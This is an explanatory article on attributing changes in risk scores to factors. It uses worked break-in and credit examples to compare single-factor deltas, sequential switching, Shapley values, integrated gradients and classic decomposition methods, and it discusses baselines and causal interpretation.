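# Breaking a Risk Score into Factor Contributions: What the Differences Explain and What They Do Not

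## What a factor's contribution to a risk score means

A risk score is a number meant to track how likely some harm is, or how large it would be. It may come from a formula, a statistical model, or a judge (a person or, more recently, a language model). People score loan applicants, industrial alarms, hospital patients, tax returns, the dangers of AI and the behaviour of AI agents. In all of these fields, they explain a score by listing factors and the points each one added.

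Take a made-up example. A company rates the weekly risk of a break-in to one of its computer systems with the formula

score = 30 + 10 × alerts + 5 × exposure

where "alerts" is the number of security warnings that week and "exposure" is the number of services that outsiders can reach from the internet. In one week there is 1 alert and the exposure is 2, so the score is 30 + 10 + 10 = 50. Some weeks later there are 3 alerts and the exposure is 4, so the score is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80. The score has risen by 30. Two more alerts at 10 points each make 20 of that, two more exposed services at 5 points each make the other 10, and nothing is left over.

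A factor is one input to the score, or one part of the system that produces it, that receives a share of the score. The baseline is the state used for comparison, here the earlier week. A delta is the change in the score when one factor switches between its baseline and current values. A contribution is the amount of the score difference that a method assigns to one factor, and the attribution is the full list of contributions, here 20 for alerts and 10 for exposure.

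A delta is a measurement that anyone can make by running the formula twice, while a contribution is an allocation. The two are equal in this example because the score is a plain sum. Raising alerts from 1 to 3 adds 20 points whether exposure is 2 (50 to 70) or 4 (60 to 80). If the formula multiplied alerts by exposure, the delta would depend on exposure (an interaction), and someone would have to choose a rule for settling on a single contribution. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied to machine-learning models under the name SHAP.

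Even when a score is a plain sum, the contributions depend on the baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output requires specifying what the input should have been instead. If the baseline is an average week with 2 alerts, an exposure of 3 and a score of 65, alerts contribute 10 points to the score of 80 and exposure contributes 5. If the baseline is a week with no alerts and no exposure, they contribute 30 and 20. Both breakdowns are correct, but either is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

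Real additive scores are common. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, trace them to a 1928 parole model and reserve the term "risk score" for models in which a user adds up a few small numbers by hand. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, with a fixed number of points for each measurement that crosses a threshold. Ustun and Rudin give the example of CHADS2, a stroke score with points chosen by a panel of experts. A patient gets 1 point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). A table then converts the total into a probability: 1.9% for 0 points, 4.0% for 2, 8.5% for 4 and 18.2% for 6.

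An earlier stroke always adds 2 points to the risk score, but how much it raises the probability depends on the patient's other conditions. The increase is 2.1 percentage points for a patient with none of them and 9.7 for a patient with all four. The stroke's contribution is a single number only in points, because only the points are a plain sum.

### Three claims in one sentence

Back to the company. Someone reports that "alerts added 20 points". They might mean any of the following:

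1. Changing the alerts input from 1 to 3 raises the output of the formula by 20.
2. Something happened that pushed the number of alerts from 1 to 3, and this is why the score is 20 points higher.
3. Getting the number of alerts back down would make a break-in less likely.

These are claims about the calculation, the causes of the inputs, and the harm. They are easy to confuse because the same number appears, or seems to appear, in all of them, but they need very different evidence.

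The claim about the calculation requires the least information to check. One needs the formula (or the ability to run the model on chosen inputs), the recorded inputs and a stated baseline. Someone who doesn't know what a security alert is could check it. The claim is still causal in a narrow sense, because a program's inputs cause its output. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, note that such causes are easier to establish than causes in nature, because one can change the input and watch what the system does. Janzing and colleagues make the limits of this explicit by using separate symbols for an object's real features and the values fed into the algorithm, which are normally equal. An analyst who reruns the score with a different number changes only the value fed in, and so doesn't need to know how the real features affect each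 other.

The formula contains no information about what caused its inputs. The number of alerts may have risen because the newly exposed services attracted more probing, or because an engineer installed more sensitive detection software. Both explanations are consistent with the same inputs, formula and attribution. To distinguish between them, an analyst could look at the change log, check whether the new alerts concern the newly exposed services, and compare other systems that got the same software but no new exposure.

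The standard way to write down such a story is a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable gets its value from its direct causes and an independent noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For the first story, the equation might be

alerts = exposure − 1 + noise

with the noise at zero in both weeks. Now the attribution looks rather different. The increase in exposure produced both extra alerts, so it accounts for the whole rise of 30 points, 10 of them directly and 20 by way of the alerts. The calculation still gives exposure only 10 points. There's no contradiction here, since the 10 answers a question about the formula and the 30 answers a question about the company's network.

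An intervention means setting a variable to a value from outside, rather than observing that value. In a structural causal model, this is done by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If the company observes a week with 1 alert, exposure was probably low that week, but if an engineer muted the detectors so that only 1 alert got through, the low count is no evidence about exposure.

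Muting the detectors also shows how the claim about the harm can be wrong. It reduces the alerts from 3 to 1 and the score from 80 to 60, as the attribution predicts, but it doesn't make burglary any harder. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give a medical example in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. A hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, and symptoms are among its inputs. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the prediction and get in, but is just as infected. König and colleagues call a change in the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the real condition "improvement". *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses "gaming" for actions that change the prediction but not the real condition.

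Even a very accurate score has this problem. Ustun and Rudin treat calibration as the main goal in building a risk score, meaning that the predicted risk at each score should match how often the harm occurs. But that match holds for weeks like those in the records, when people mostly left the detectors alone. Once people start changing the inputs, the relation between score and harm can change, and König and colleagues note that machine-learning models aren't designed to predict accurately under those conditions.

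So the claim about the harm needs evidence of how the harm changes when someone intervenes. The best evidence would come from a trial that closed the exposed services on a random selection of systems and compared break-ins between those systems and the rest. Without a trial, the claim requires assumptions. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal score for explanations, lists the usual ones. The action must be well defined, cases with and without it must be comparable after accounting for recorded differences, both kinds of case must occur in the relevant circumstances, and one must specify whether acting on one case affects others. The causal knowledge needed also depends on how specific the claim is. For König and colleagues, a diagram of which variables affect which, with no hidden common causes, is enough to estimate the average effect of an action among similar people, but estimating the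 effect for one particular person, given everything observed about them, requires the full set of equations.

Conversely, *CAS* notes that an intervention can have a real effect on the outcome and still get little importance in the prediction. If staff training prevents break-ins, it does so even though its contribution in the company's formula is zero. *FADO* (2026) explains that a predictive attribution identifies the features the model relies on, while a causal one identifies the features to intervene on. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists, among the ways that explanations mislead, correctly identifying what drives the model and then wrongly implying that the same thing drives events in the world. This is probably the mistake to worry about most with a plain sum like the company's, because the arithmetic is so obviously right.

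### Attribution and counterfactual explanation

An attribution gives the amount each factor added to the score, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual as a case where some variables have different values, the rest stay the same, and the score is different. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

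It's tempting to think that one can read the second kind of explanation off the first. One can't, at least not from the contributions alone. Suppose that the company orders an outside review whenever the score reaches a certain threshold. The score is 80, and the attribution is 20 for alerts and 10 for exposure wherever the threshold lies. Here is what would have avoided the review, if the only possible changes are to put a factor back to its baseline value:

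| Threshold for a review | Changes that would have avoided it |
|---|---|
| 75 | Alerts back to 1 (score 60), or exposure back to 2 (score 70) |
| 65 | Alerts back to 1 (score 60) |
| 55 | Alerts back to 1 and exposure back to 2, together (score 50) |

Exposure adds 10 points to the score, but with the threshold at 65, putting exposure back would not have changed the decision. With the threshold at 55, neither change would alter the decision by itself. The table follows Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs whose change alters the decision, while changing only some of them does not.

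Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a credit model. For one applicant, the loan amount is assigned a contribution of roughly +2.5 percentage points to the estimated probability of default, and other features are assigned their own contributions. An applicant can't tell from these figures whether a smaller loan would have been approved. The researchers then give three counterfactual explanations for the refusal: the loan amount was above average, the income was below average, or two credit-score inputs were both below average. Changing the values in any one explanation to the average would have changed the decision.

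A risk score usually has several counterfactual explanations, and which one makes the "smallest" change depends on how one measures distance. With the threshold at 75, for example, the measure determines whether one fewer alert is a smaller change than two fewer exposed services. Wachter and colleagues leave such choices to the case at hand. Some counterfactual explanations are also useless as advice. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack but would not have warned him if he were a woman. That explanation may well be true, but he can't act on it.

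The word "counterfactual" can also mislead, because people who work on causation use it for something stronger. Suppose the company's exposure had stayed at 2. Under the definition of Wachter and colleagues, the 3 alerts stay as they are and the score would be 70. They say that statements of this kind need no knowledge of causes in the world. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the causal sense, which is about what would have followed from a different intervention, given what was actually observed and with outside circumstances held fixed. In the procedure König and colleagues describe, one infers the noise from the observations (here zero), sets exposure to 2, and recomputes everything downstream. If the equation for alerts given earlier is right, there would have been only 1 alert and the score would be 50.

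### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the explained system behaves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly assume that the reasons shown with it are what produced it.

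Suppose the company's security officer mistakenly swaps the numbers and reports that exposure added 20 points and alerts added 10. The total is still 30, and a manager who worries about exposed services may find this version more convincing than the true one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs. This principle would catch the mistake, because someone who believed the officer's version would count 5 points per alert and expect a score of 75 with one fewer alert, whereas the formula gives 70.

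A three-term formula needs no such test because anyone can read the calculation directly, which nobody can do with a large model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, and they doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation that loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

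## How the contributions are calculated

The company's weekly score was a plain sum, so each factor had a single delta and nobody had to choose a rule. Estimates of harm often multiply their factors instead. Suppose the company also works out what break-ins are likely to cost it in a year:

annual expected harm = attempts × success probability × harm per success

Last year there were 10 attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of success, and each success cost $2 million. The expected harm was therefore 10 × 0.1 × $2 million = $2 million. This year it is 20 × 0.3 × $3 million = $18 million. The breakdown divides this $16 million increase among the three factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of the same form for AI-assisted attacks.

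The baseline is last year. Since each factor can take last year's value or this year's, there are eight versions of the calculation:

| Factors at this year's value | Expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Attempts | 4 |
| Success probability | 6 |
| Harm per success | 3 |
| Attempts and success probability | 12 |
| Attempts and harm per success | 6 |
| Success probability and harm per success | 9 |
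| All three | 18 |

### Switching a single factor

If only the attempts change from last year, the harm goes from 2 to 4, so the delta is 2 (all deltas and contributions in this example are in millions of dollars). Changing only the success probability gives a delta of 4, and changing only the harm per success gives a delta of 1. These deltas add up to 7, which leaves 9 of the total increase of 16 unexplained.

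One can also start from this year's values and reset a single factor to its earlier value, keeping the changes in the others. Resetting the attempts lowers the harm from 18 to 9, a delta of 9. The delta is 12 for the success probability and 6 for the harm per success. The three deltas sum to 27, which is 11 more than the increase of 16.

Both sets of numbers are correct. Under last year's conditions, each extra attempt adds $0.2 million to the estimate (a 0.1 chance of losing $2 million). Under this year's conditions, it adds $0.9 million (a 0.3 chance of losing $3 million). So the ten extra attempts would have added $2 million if nothing else had changed, and removing them now would lower the estimate by $9 million.

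The rest of the increase comes from interactions between the factors. When attempts and success probability change together, the harm rises from 2 to 12, an increase of 10. Their separate deltas are 2 and 4, so the interaction between them is the remaining 4. The same subtraction gives 1 for attempts and harm per success, and 2 for success probability and harm per success. The single deltas total 7 and the pair interactions total 7, which accounts for 14 of the full increase of 16. The remaining 2 appears only when all three factors change.

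*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) gives the general version, in which n factors have 2^n − 1 terms, one for each single factor or group of factors. The term for a group is the score after switching the whole group, minus the baseline score and the terms for every single factor and smaller group within it. The terms always add up to the full change in the score.

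This explains both of the wrong totals. The deltas from last year leave out every interaction. Each delta from this year includes every interaction involving its factor, so their sum counts each pair term twice and the triple term three times: 7 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 2 = 27. For attempts alone, the gap between the two deltas is 9 − 2 = 7, which is the sum of the three interactions that involve attempts (4 + 1 + 2). Borgonovo and Rabitti describe this as a mirroring effect in *Screening*. It's useful because two easy-to-compute deltas per factor show how much interaction the factor is involved in, without working out any of the interaction terms.

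### Switching factors in sequence

Someone who updates a spreadsheet one cell at a time, noting the total after each change, will get contributions that add up to 16. They will also get different contributions if they update the cells in a different order. There are six possible orders:

| Order of switching | Attempts | Success probability | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, probability, harm | 2 | 8 | 6 |
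| Attempts, harm, probability | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Probability, attempts, harm | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability, harm, attempts | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Harm, attempts, probability | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Harm, probability, attempts | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Attempts contribute 2 if they change first and 9 if they change last. In general, each interaction is credited entirely to whichever of its factors changes last, because the interaction appears only when that factor changes.

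Sometimes the changes have a natural order, for example if they happened one after another and the aim is to describe how the estimate moved. Otherwise someone has to choose an order. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) describes a "greedy" rule for counterfactual explanations, which compare a refused applicant with a version of the applicant whom the model would approve. At each step, the rule makes whichever remaining change raises the score most. In one of the paper's loan examples, the applicant's age, salary, sex and state of residence all change. The rule changes sex first, but the change of state then moves the score more, because state has a smaller effect until sex has changed.

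In the break-in example, the greedy rule starts with the success probability, because its delta of 4 is the largest. Attempts come next and get 6, and harm per success gets the remaining 6. The factor with the largest delta therefore gets the smallest contribution. This happens because all the interactions here are positive, which favours factors that go later. The greedy rule is a reasonable way to plan a series of changes, but it seems a poor way to assign credit for them.

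### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders, so no single order has to be chosen. The averages of the three columns above are 31/6, 46/6 and 19/6, so attempts contribute 5.17, success probability 7.67 and harm per success 3.17. These add up to 16, apart from rounding.

The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same delta. Let v(S) be the change in the score when the factors in the set S are switched to their current values and the rest stay at the baseline. With n factors, the contribution of factor i is

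φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is a delta for factor i. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For attempts, S can be empty (delta 2, weight 1/3), success probability alone (delta 6, weight 1/6), harm per success alone (delta 3, weight 1/6), or both (delta 9, weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 5.17.

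Borgonovo and colleagues prove that one can get the same result by adding a factor's own single delta to an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. For attempts, that is 2 + 4/2 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 5.17. This is probably the easiest way to see that a Shapley value keeps all the interactions but splits each one equally among the factors involved.

If none of the terms is negative, the Shapley value therefore lies between the delta from the baseline and the delta from the current state. For attempts, the Shapley value is 5.17, which lies between 2 and 9. Borgonovo and colleagues call this the bracketing property. It can fail when there are negative interactions.

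Why equal pieces? The argument is that four requirements (axioms) leave no other option:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the contributions add up to the whole change in the score.
- Symmetry: if two factors have the same delta whenever they are added to the same set of other factors, they get the same contribution.
- Null player: a factor whose switching never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, a factor's contribution to the sum is the sum of its contributions to the two.

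Additivity lets us treat each interaction term as a separate score. The term adds nothing until all of its factors have switched, so those factors are interchangeable and symmetry gives them equal shares. Factors outside the term don't affect it and get zero. Efficiency makes the shares add up to the term's total.

Borgonovo and colleagues count only efficiency, symmetry and additivity as axioms and mention the null-player property as a further result. Meulemeester and colleagues list all four. The null-player property has to be assumed because the other three don't imply it. Splitting the 16 into three equal parts of 5.33 satisfies those three, and an equal split would still satisfy them if the number of attempts hadn't changed.

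The methods covered so far each miss one or two of these properties. Switching a single factor, from either end, lacks efficiency but satisfies the rest. A fixed sequence satisfies efficiency, the null-player property and additivity, but lacks symmetry. Suppose attempts and success probability both double, raising the harm from 2 to 8. The two factors play identical roles, but the one switched first gets 2 and the other gets 4. The greedy rule also breaks symmetry when factors tie, and it lacks additivity because the best order for the sum of two scores may not be the best order for either score.

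The symmetry and null-player axioms are hard to object to. The efficiency axiom constrains the form of the answer, and it is no use to someone who wants to know what happens if a single factor changes.

### Moving all the factors gradually

Switching moves a factor from one value to the other in a single jump. Integrated gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs, moves all the factors at once in tiny steps. At each step, it multiplies the small change in each factor by the score's current sensitivity to that factor, and then it adds up the products. With a straight path from baseline to current values, the contribution is

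contribution of factor i = (current value − baseline value) × average slope of the score in factor i along the path

At the start of the path, one more attempt adds $0.2 million. Halfway along, the success probability is 0.2 and the harm per success is $2.5 million, so one more attempt adds $0.5 million. At the end, it adds $0.9 million. The average over the path is $0.517 million per attempt, so the ten extra attempts contribute $5.17 million. The other two factors contribute $7.67 million and $3.17 million.

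These are the Shapley values again, because the straight path also splits every interaction equally among its factors. When the factors have covered a fraction t of the distance, the single deltas have reached a fraction t of their final amounts, the pair interactions t² and the triple interaction t³. At the halfway point the harm is thus 2 + 7/2 + 7/4 + 2/8 = 7.5, which matches 15 × 0.2 × 2.5. The two factors in a pair interaction are always equally far along, so each accounts for half of its growth at every moment. Each factor in the triple interaction likewise accounts for a third.

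The Shapley value and integrated gradients agree for any formula made by adding and multiplying factors in which no term multiplies a factor by itself. They can differ for other formulas. For example, if the score is x² × y and both inputs go from 0 to 1, switching either input alone leaves the score at 0, and switching both raises it to 1. The Shapley value uses only these endpoints, where the two inputs have the same effect, so it gives each 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y because it also uses the values in between, where x and y affect the score differently.

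Logarithms offer another way out for products. This year's harm is 9 times last year's, because attempts doubled, the success probability tripled and the harm per success went up by half: 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum with no interactions. One can then divide the 16 in proportion:

contribution of factor i = 16 × ln(ratio for factor i) / ln(9)

Attempts get 5.05, success probability 8.00 and harm per success 2.95. Success probability gets exactly half because tripling twice makes 9.

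These contributions are close but not equal to the Shapley values. Integrated gradients would give the same contributions along a curved path, where each factor grows by a constant percentage per step, instead of a straight path, where it grows by a constant amount. Neither path is more correct than the other unless there's reason to think the factors followed one of them.

The logarithmic shares are complete and satisfy symmetry and the null-player property, but they lack additivity. If the harm per success consists of direct losses of $1 million in both years and response costs that rose from $1 million to $2 million, an analyst could run the method separately on each kind of cost. Attempts would then get 1.93 for the direct losses and 3.07 for the response costs, a total of 5.00, whereas running the method once on the combined cost gives 5.05. The Shapley values for attempts are 2 and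 3.17, which add up to 5.17, the same as for the combined cost. The logarithmic method also fails if a factor starts at zero, and it has no obvious extension to formulas that aren't products.

| Method | Attempts | Success probability | Harm per success | Sum | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor switched, from last year | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | Efficiency |
| One factor put back, from this year | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 | Efficiency |
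| Fixed sequence (attempts, probability, harm) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 | Symmetry |
| Shapley value | 5.17 | 7.67 | 3.17 | 16 | None of the four |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 5.17 | 7.67 | 3.17 | 16 | None here, but symmetry for some formulas |
| Logarithmic shares | 5.05 | 8.00 | 2.95 | 16 | Additivity |

All the complete methods that treat the factors alike rank success probability first, attempts second and harm per success third. Someone who only wants the ranking could use any of them here. The fixed sequence in the table ranks attempts last.

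### The cost of an exact calculation

An exact Shapley calculation needs the score for every combination of factors. With n factors, that takes 2^n runs, or 8 for three factors, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. A million runs may be fine for a spreadsheet formula, but they aren't feasible for a large model or a test that takes an hour. The greedy rule is appealing largely because its number of runs grows only with the square of n.

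The usual remedy is to sample random orders. For each one, the analyst switches the factors in that order and records each factor's delta. The average of a factor's deltas is an estimate of its Shapley value. Each order takes about n runs for n factors, so 100 random orders of twenty factors take about 2,000 runs instead of a million. The deltas in each order add up to the full change, so the estimated contributions do too, even when the sample is too small for them to be accurate.

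The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the break-in example, the deltas for attempts range from 2 to 9 with a standard deviation of about 3, so 100 orders would give an estimate of 5.17 with a typical error of 0.3. Cutting that error to 0.03 would take 10,000 orders. Sampling is unnecessary in this example because there are only six possible orders, but the same arithmetic applies to twenty factors. If there were no interactions, one order would be enough, because a factor's delta would be the same in every order.

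SHAP needs more model runs because its usual baseline is an average over many records, so each combination of inputs may need a run for every record. With 100 records and twenty inputs, that would be about 100 million runs. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, scores a sample of combinations and fits a regression to the results. Meulemeester and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's contributions can change with the sample drawn. TreeSHAP is faster and calculates the contributions from the model's structure, but it works only for models built from decision trees.

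Leaving out factors that haven't changed also reduces the number of model runs. In a comparison of two states, any input with the same value in both is a null player and gets a contribution of zero. Meulemeester and colleagues use this in their Shapley method for counterfactual explanations. If a credit model has 100 inputs but only five differ between the refused applicant and the approved version, 32 runs are enough.

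### Where the methods come from

Several fields came across the problem of the leftover interaction, mostly independently, and settled it in different ways.

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa wanted to know how much of the difference between, for example, two groups' death rates was due to their different age distributions, and how much to different death rates at the same age. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) describes two versions of her method. One has separate components for composition, rates, and the interaction between them. The other has no interaction component, because it multiplies the difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and the difference in rates by the average of their compositions.

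The break-ins can illustrate both versions if we leave out cost and count only successful attacks, which rose from 10 × 0.1 = 1 to 20 × 0.3 = 6. With three components, attempts contribute 1, success probability contributes 2, and the interaction contributes 2. With two components, the ten extra attempts contribute 2 at the average probability of 0.2, and the 0.2 increase in probability contributes 3 at the average of 15 attempts. Averaging splits the interaction equally between the two factors, so for two factors this is the Shapley value, though Kitagawa was working in a different tradition.

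Economists use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It splits the gap between two groups' average wages into a part due to different characteristics, such as education, and a part due to different regression coefficients, meaning that the same characteristics go with different pay. Oaxaca interpreted the second part as an estimate of discrimination. The analyst must choose which coefficients to use to value the difference in characteristics. Using one group's coefficients amounts to switching characteristics and coefficients in sequence, while averaging the two groups' coefficients is equivalent to Kitagawa's two-component version. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in which the outcome is yes-or-no and the explanatory variables are categorical.

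Simple averages are not enough when there are more than two factors. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, devotes a chapter to rates that are products of two, three or more factors. One example compares the 1981 birth rates of Austria and Chile, each expressed as a product of three factors. Das Gupta also supplies a computer program that handles up to ten factors.

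The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint earnings of a group of players when different subgroups could earn different amounts on their own. The method described above replaces the players with factors and the earnings with a score.

A probabilistic risk analysis of a nuclear reactor estimates the chance of an accident from the failure chances of pumps, valves and other components. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for these analyses. Risk reduction worth is how much the risk would fall if a component were perfectly reliable, and risk achievement worth is how much it would rise if the component had failed. Both start from the current state and move one component to an extreme value. Vesely and colleagues recommend using risk reduction worth to choose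 what to improve and risk achievement worth to decide what most needs maintenance.

To see why both measures are needed, imagine that a cooling system with two pumps fails only if both fail. The main pump fails 1 time in 1,000 and the backup fails 1 time in 10, independently, so cooling fails 1 time in 10,000. Making either pump perfect would eliminate the risk, so their risk reduction worth is the same. But the risk would be 1,000 times as high with the main pump out of service and 10 times as high with the backup out, a difference that only risk achievement worth reflects.

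Neither measure is complete, and neither was designed to be. In the pump example, each pump accounts for 100% of the risk in the sense that perfecting it removes all the risk, so the two contributions add up to 200%. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the measures in common use are risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely importance, which is essentially the fraction of the current risk that involves a given component. The same document warns that differently defined measures give different insights about importance, and notes that a panel of experts makes the final classification of equipment, which seems like the right way to treat numbers of this kind.

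The finite-change indices that Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2010 connect these traditions. They consist of the single deltas, the interaction terms, and the total for each factor, so they contain both Kitagawa's separate interaction and the delta from putting a factor back. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) extends them to outputs that are functions instead of single numbers, so that each contribution is also a function, and applies them to climate economy models. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP brought Shapley values into wide use for machine-learning models, although Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already applied them to individual predictions in 2010. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that when the baseline is a single point, these Shapley scores are the finite-change terms with each interaction split equally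 among its factors.

### Separate interactions or a complete list

A Shapley list doesn't show how much of the increase came from interactions between factors. Single changes account for 7 of the 16 and interactions for 9, but the list would also be 5.17, 7.67 and 3.17 if the formula were a plain sum whose terms had risen by those amounts. In a plain sum, putting the success probability back to 0.1 would lower the estimate by 7.67 regardless of the other factors. With the real formula, no two of the eight runs differ by 7.67, and the same change lowers the estimate by 12 if the other factors stay at this year's values and by 4 if they have already gone back.

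A negative interaction can cancel out a factor's effect in its Shapley value. Suppose a factor adds 2 to a score by itself but has an interaction of −4 with another factor. Its Shapley value is 2 − 4/2 = 0, the same as for a factor that does nothing, even though it raises the score by 2 when it changes alone and lowers it by 2 when the other factor has also changed. Reporting the interaction terms would make this visible. *Interactions and computer experiments* recommends calculating finite-change terms at many random points to learn where interactions are most active and whether they are synergistic (positive) or antagonistic (negative).

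However, a full set of interaction terms quickly becomes unreadable. Ten factors produce 1,023 terms, and most readers could not interpret a five-way interaction. If the company's owners ask where the $16 million came from, they need contributions that add up to $16 million. A list that totals $7 million leaves most of the increase unexplained, and one that totals $27 million accounts for more than the increase. Contributions that satisfy additivity can also be summed consistently over offices or types of attack. Completeness is a weak check, though, because it would expose a forgotten factor but not the security officer's swapped numbers from earlier.

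Interaction terms also depend on the starting state. Going from this year back to last year, the single changes lower the harm by 9, 12 and 6, or 27 in total. The pair interactions now offset 6, 3 and 4 of that reduction, because each improvement reduces the effect of the others. The triple interaction lowers the harm by another 2, and 27 − 13 + 2 = 16. The pair terms are therefore 4, 1 and 2 in one direction and 6, 3 and 4 in the other, while the Shapley values only change sign.

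The Shapley-Owen value avoids this problem by averaging the pair interaction over the possible settings of the remaining factors. For attempts and success probability, the interaction is 4 at last year's harm per success and 6 at this year's, so the average is 5 in both directions. The averages for the other two pairs are 2 and 3. These averages aren't parts of the 16. The Shapley values already include the interactions, so adding the averages to them would count the interactions twice. Efficiency isn't among the axioms that Borgonovo and colleagues list for the Shapley-Owen value.

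With three factors, there's no need to choose, because the seven separate terms (2, 4, 1, 4, 1, 2 and 2) form a complete list. With ten or twenty factors, it is practical to print three numbers for each factor: its delta from the baseline, its Shapley value, and its delta from the current state. For the break-ins, these are 2, 5.17 and 9 for attempts, 4, 7.67 and 12 for success probability, and 1, 3.17 and 6 for harm per success. The Shapley values add up to the increase, and a wide gap between a factor's two deltas means that its effect depends heavily on the other factors. For ten factors, calculating the deltas takes only 22 runs, including one for each of the two states.

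## The comparison value and the problem of correlated factors

Last year was the baseline in every breakdown of the $16 million. A different baseline can change which factor contributes most, even when the total is a plain sum of the factors.

Take the company's weekly score again (30 + 10 × alerts + 5 × exposure) and the week with 3 alerts, an exposure of 4 and a score of 80. Here are two earlier weeks that could serve as the baseline:

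| Baseline week | Baseline score | Contribution of alerts | Contribution of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alert, exposure 2 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 alerts, exposure 0 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Both rows have the same formula, current score and size of increase, but the ranking of the factors reverses. A better calculation method wouldn't prevent this, because in a plain sum a factor's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. A manager who wants to blame the exposed services can therefore choose a week that had none as the baseline.

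The purpose of the explanation usually narrows the choice of comparison value. Values from an earlier date suit an explanation of what changed, and an average suits an explanation of what is unusual about a case. "The average" is ambiguous when factors interact, because the average score can differ from the score of a record with average inputs. Suppose the score is x × y, and half the records have both inputs at 0 while the other half have both at 1. The average score is 0.5, but a record with both inputs at their average of 0.5 scores 0.25. SHAP usually starts from the average score.

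### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face this choice whenever they refuse someone a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to specific reasons, so a lender that uses a points system has to decide which factors to name.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a single method. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, describes two acceptable methods. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points "fell furthest below the average score". One uses the average for applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one is also acceptable.

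The two can give different reasons for the same refusal. In this made-up example, the pass mark is 175 and the applicant has 142 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Current debt | 42 | 47 | 5 | 60 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 47 | 17 |
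| Recent applications | 20 | 27 | 7 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 142 | 179 | 37 | 217 | 75 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who barely passed produces "length of credit history" and "payment record", while comparing the applicant with all applicants produces "payment record" and "current debt". Either letter would be acceptable. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. With four reasons, this applicant would get the same list in a different order, so the comparison group matters most when a system scores many factors.

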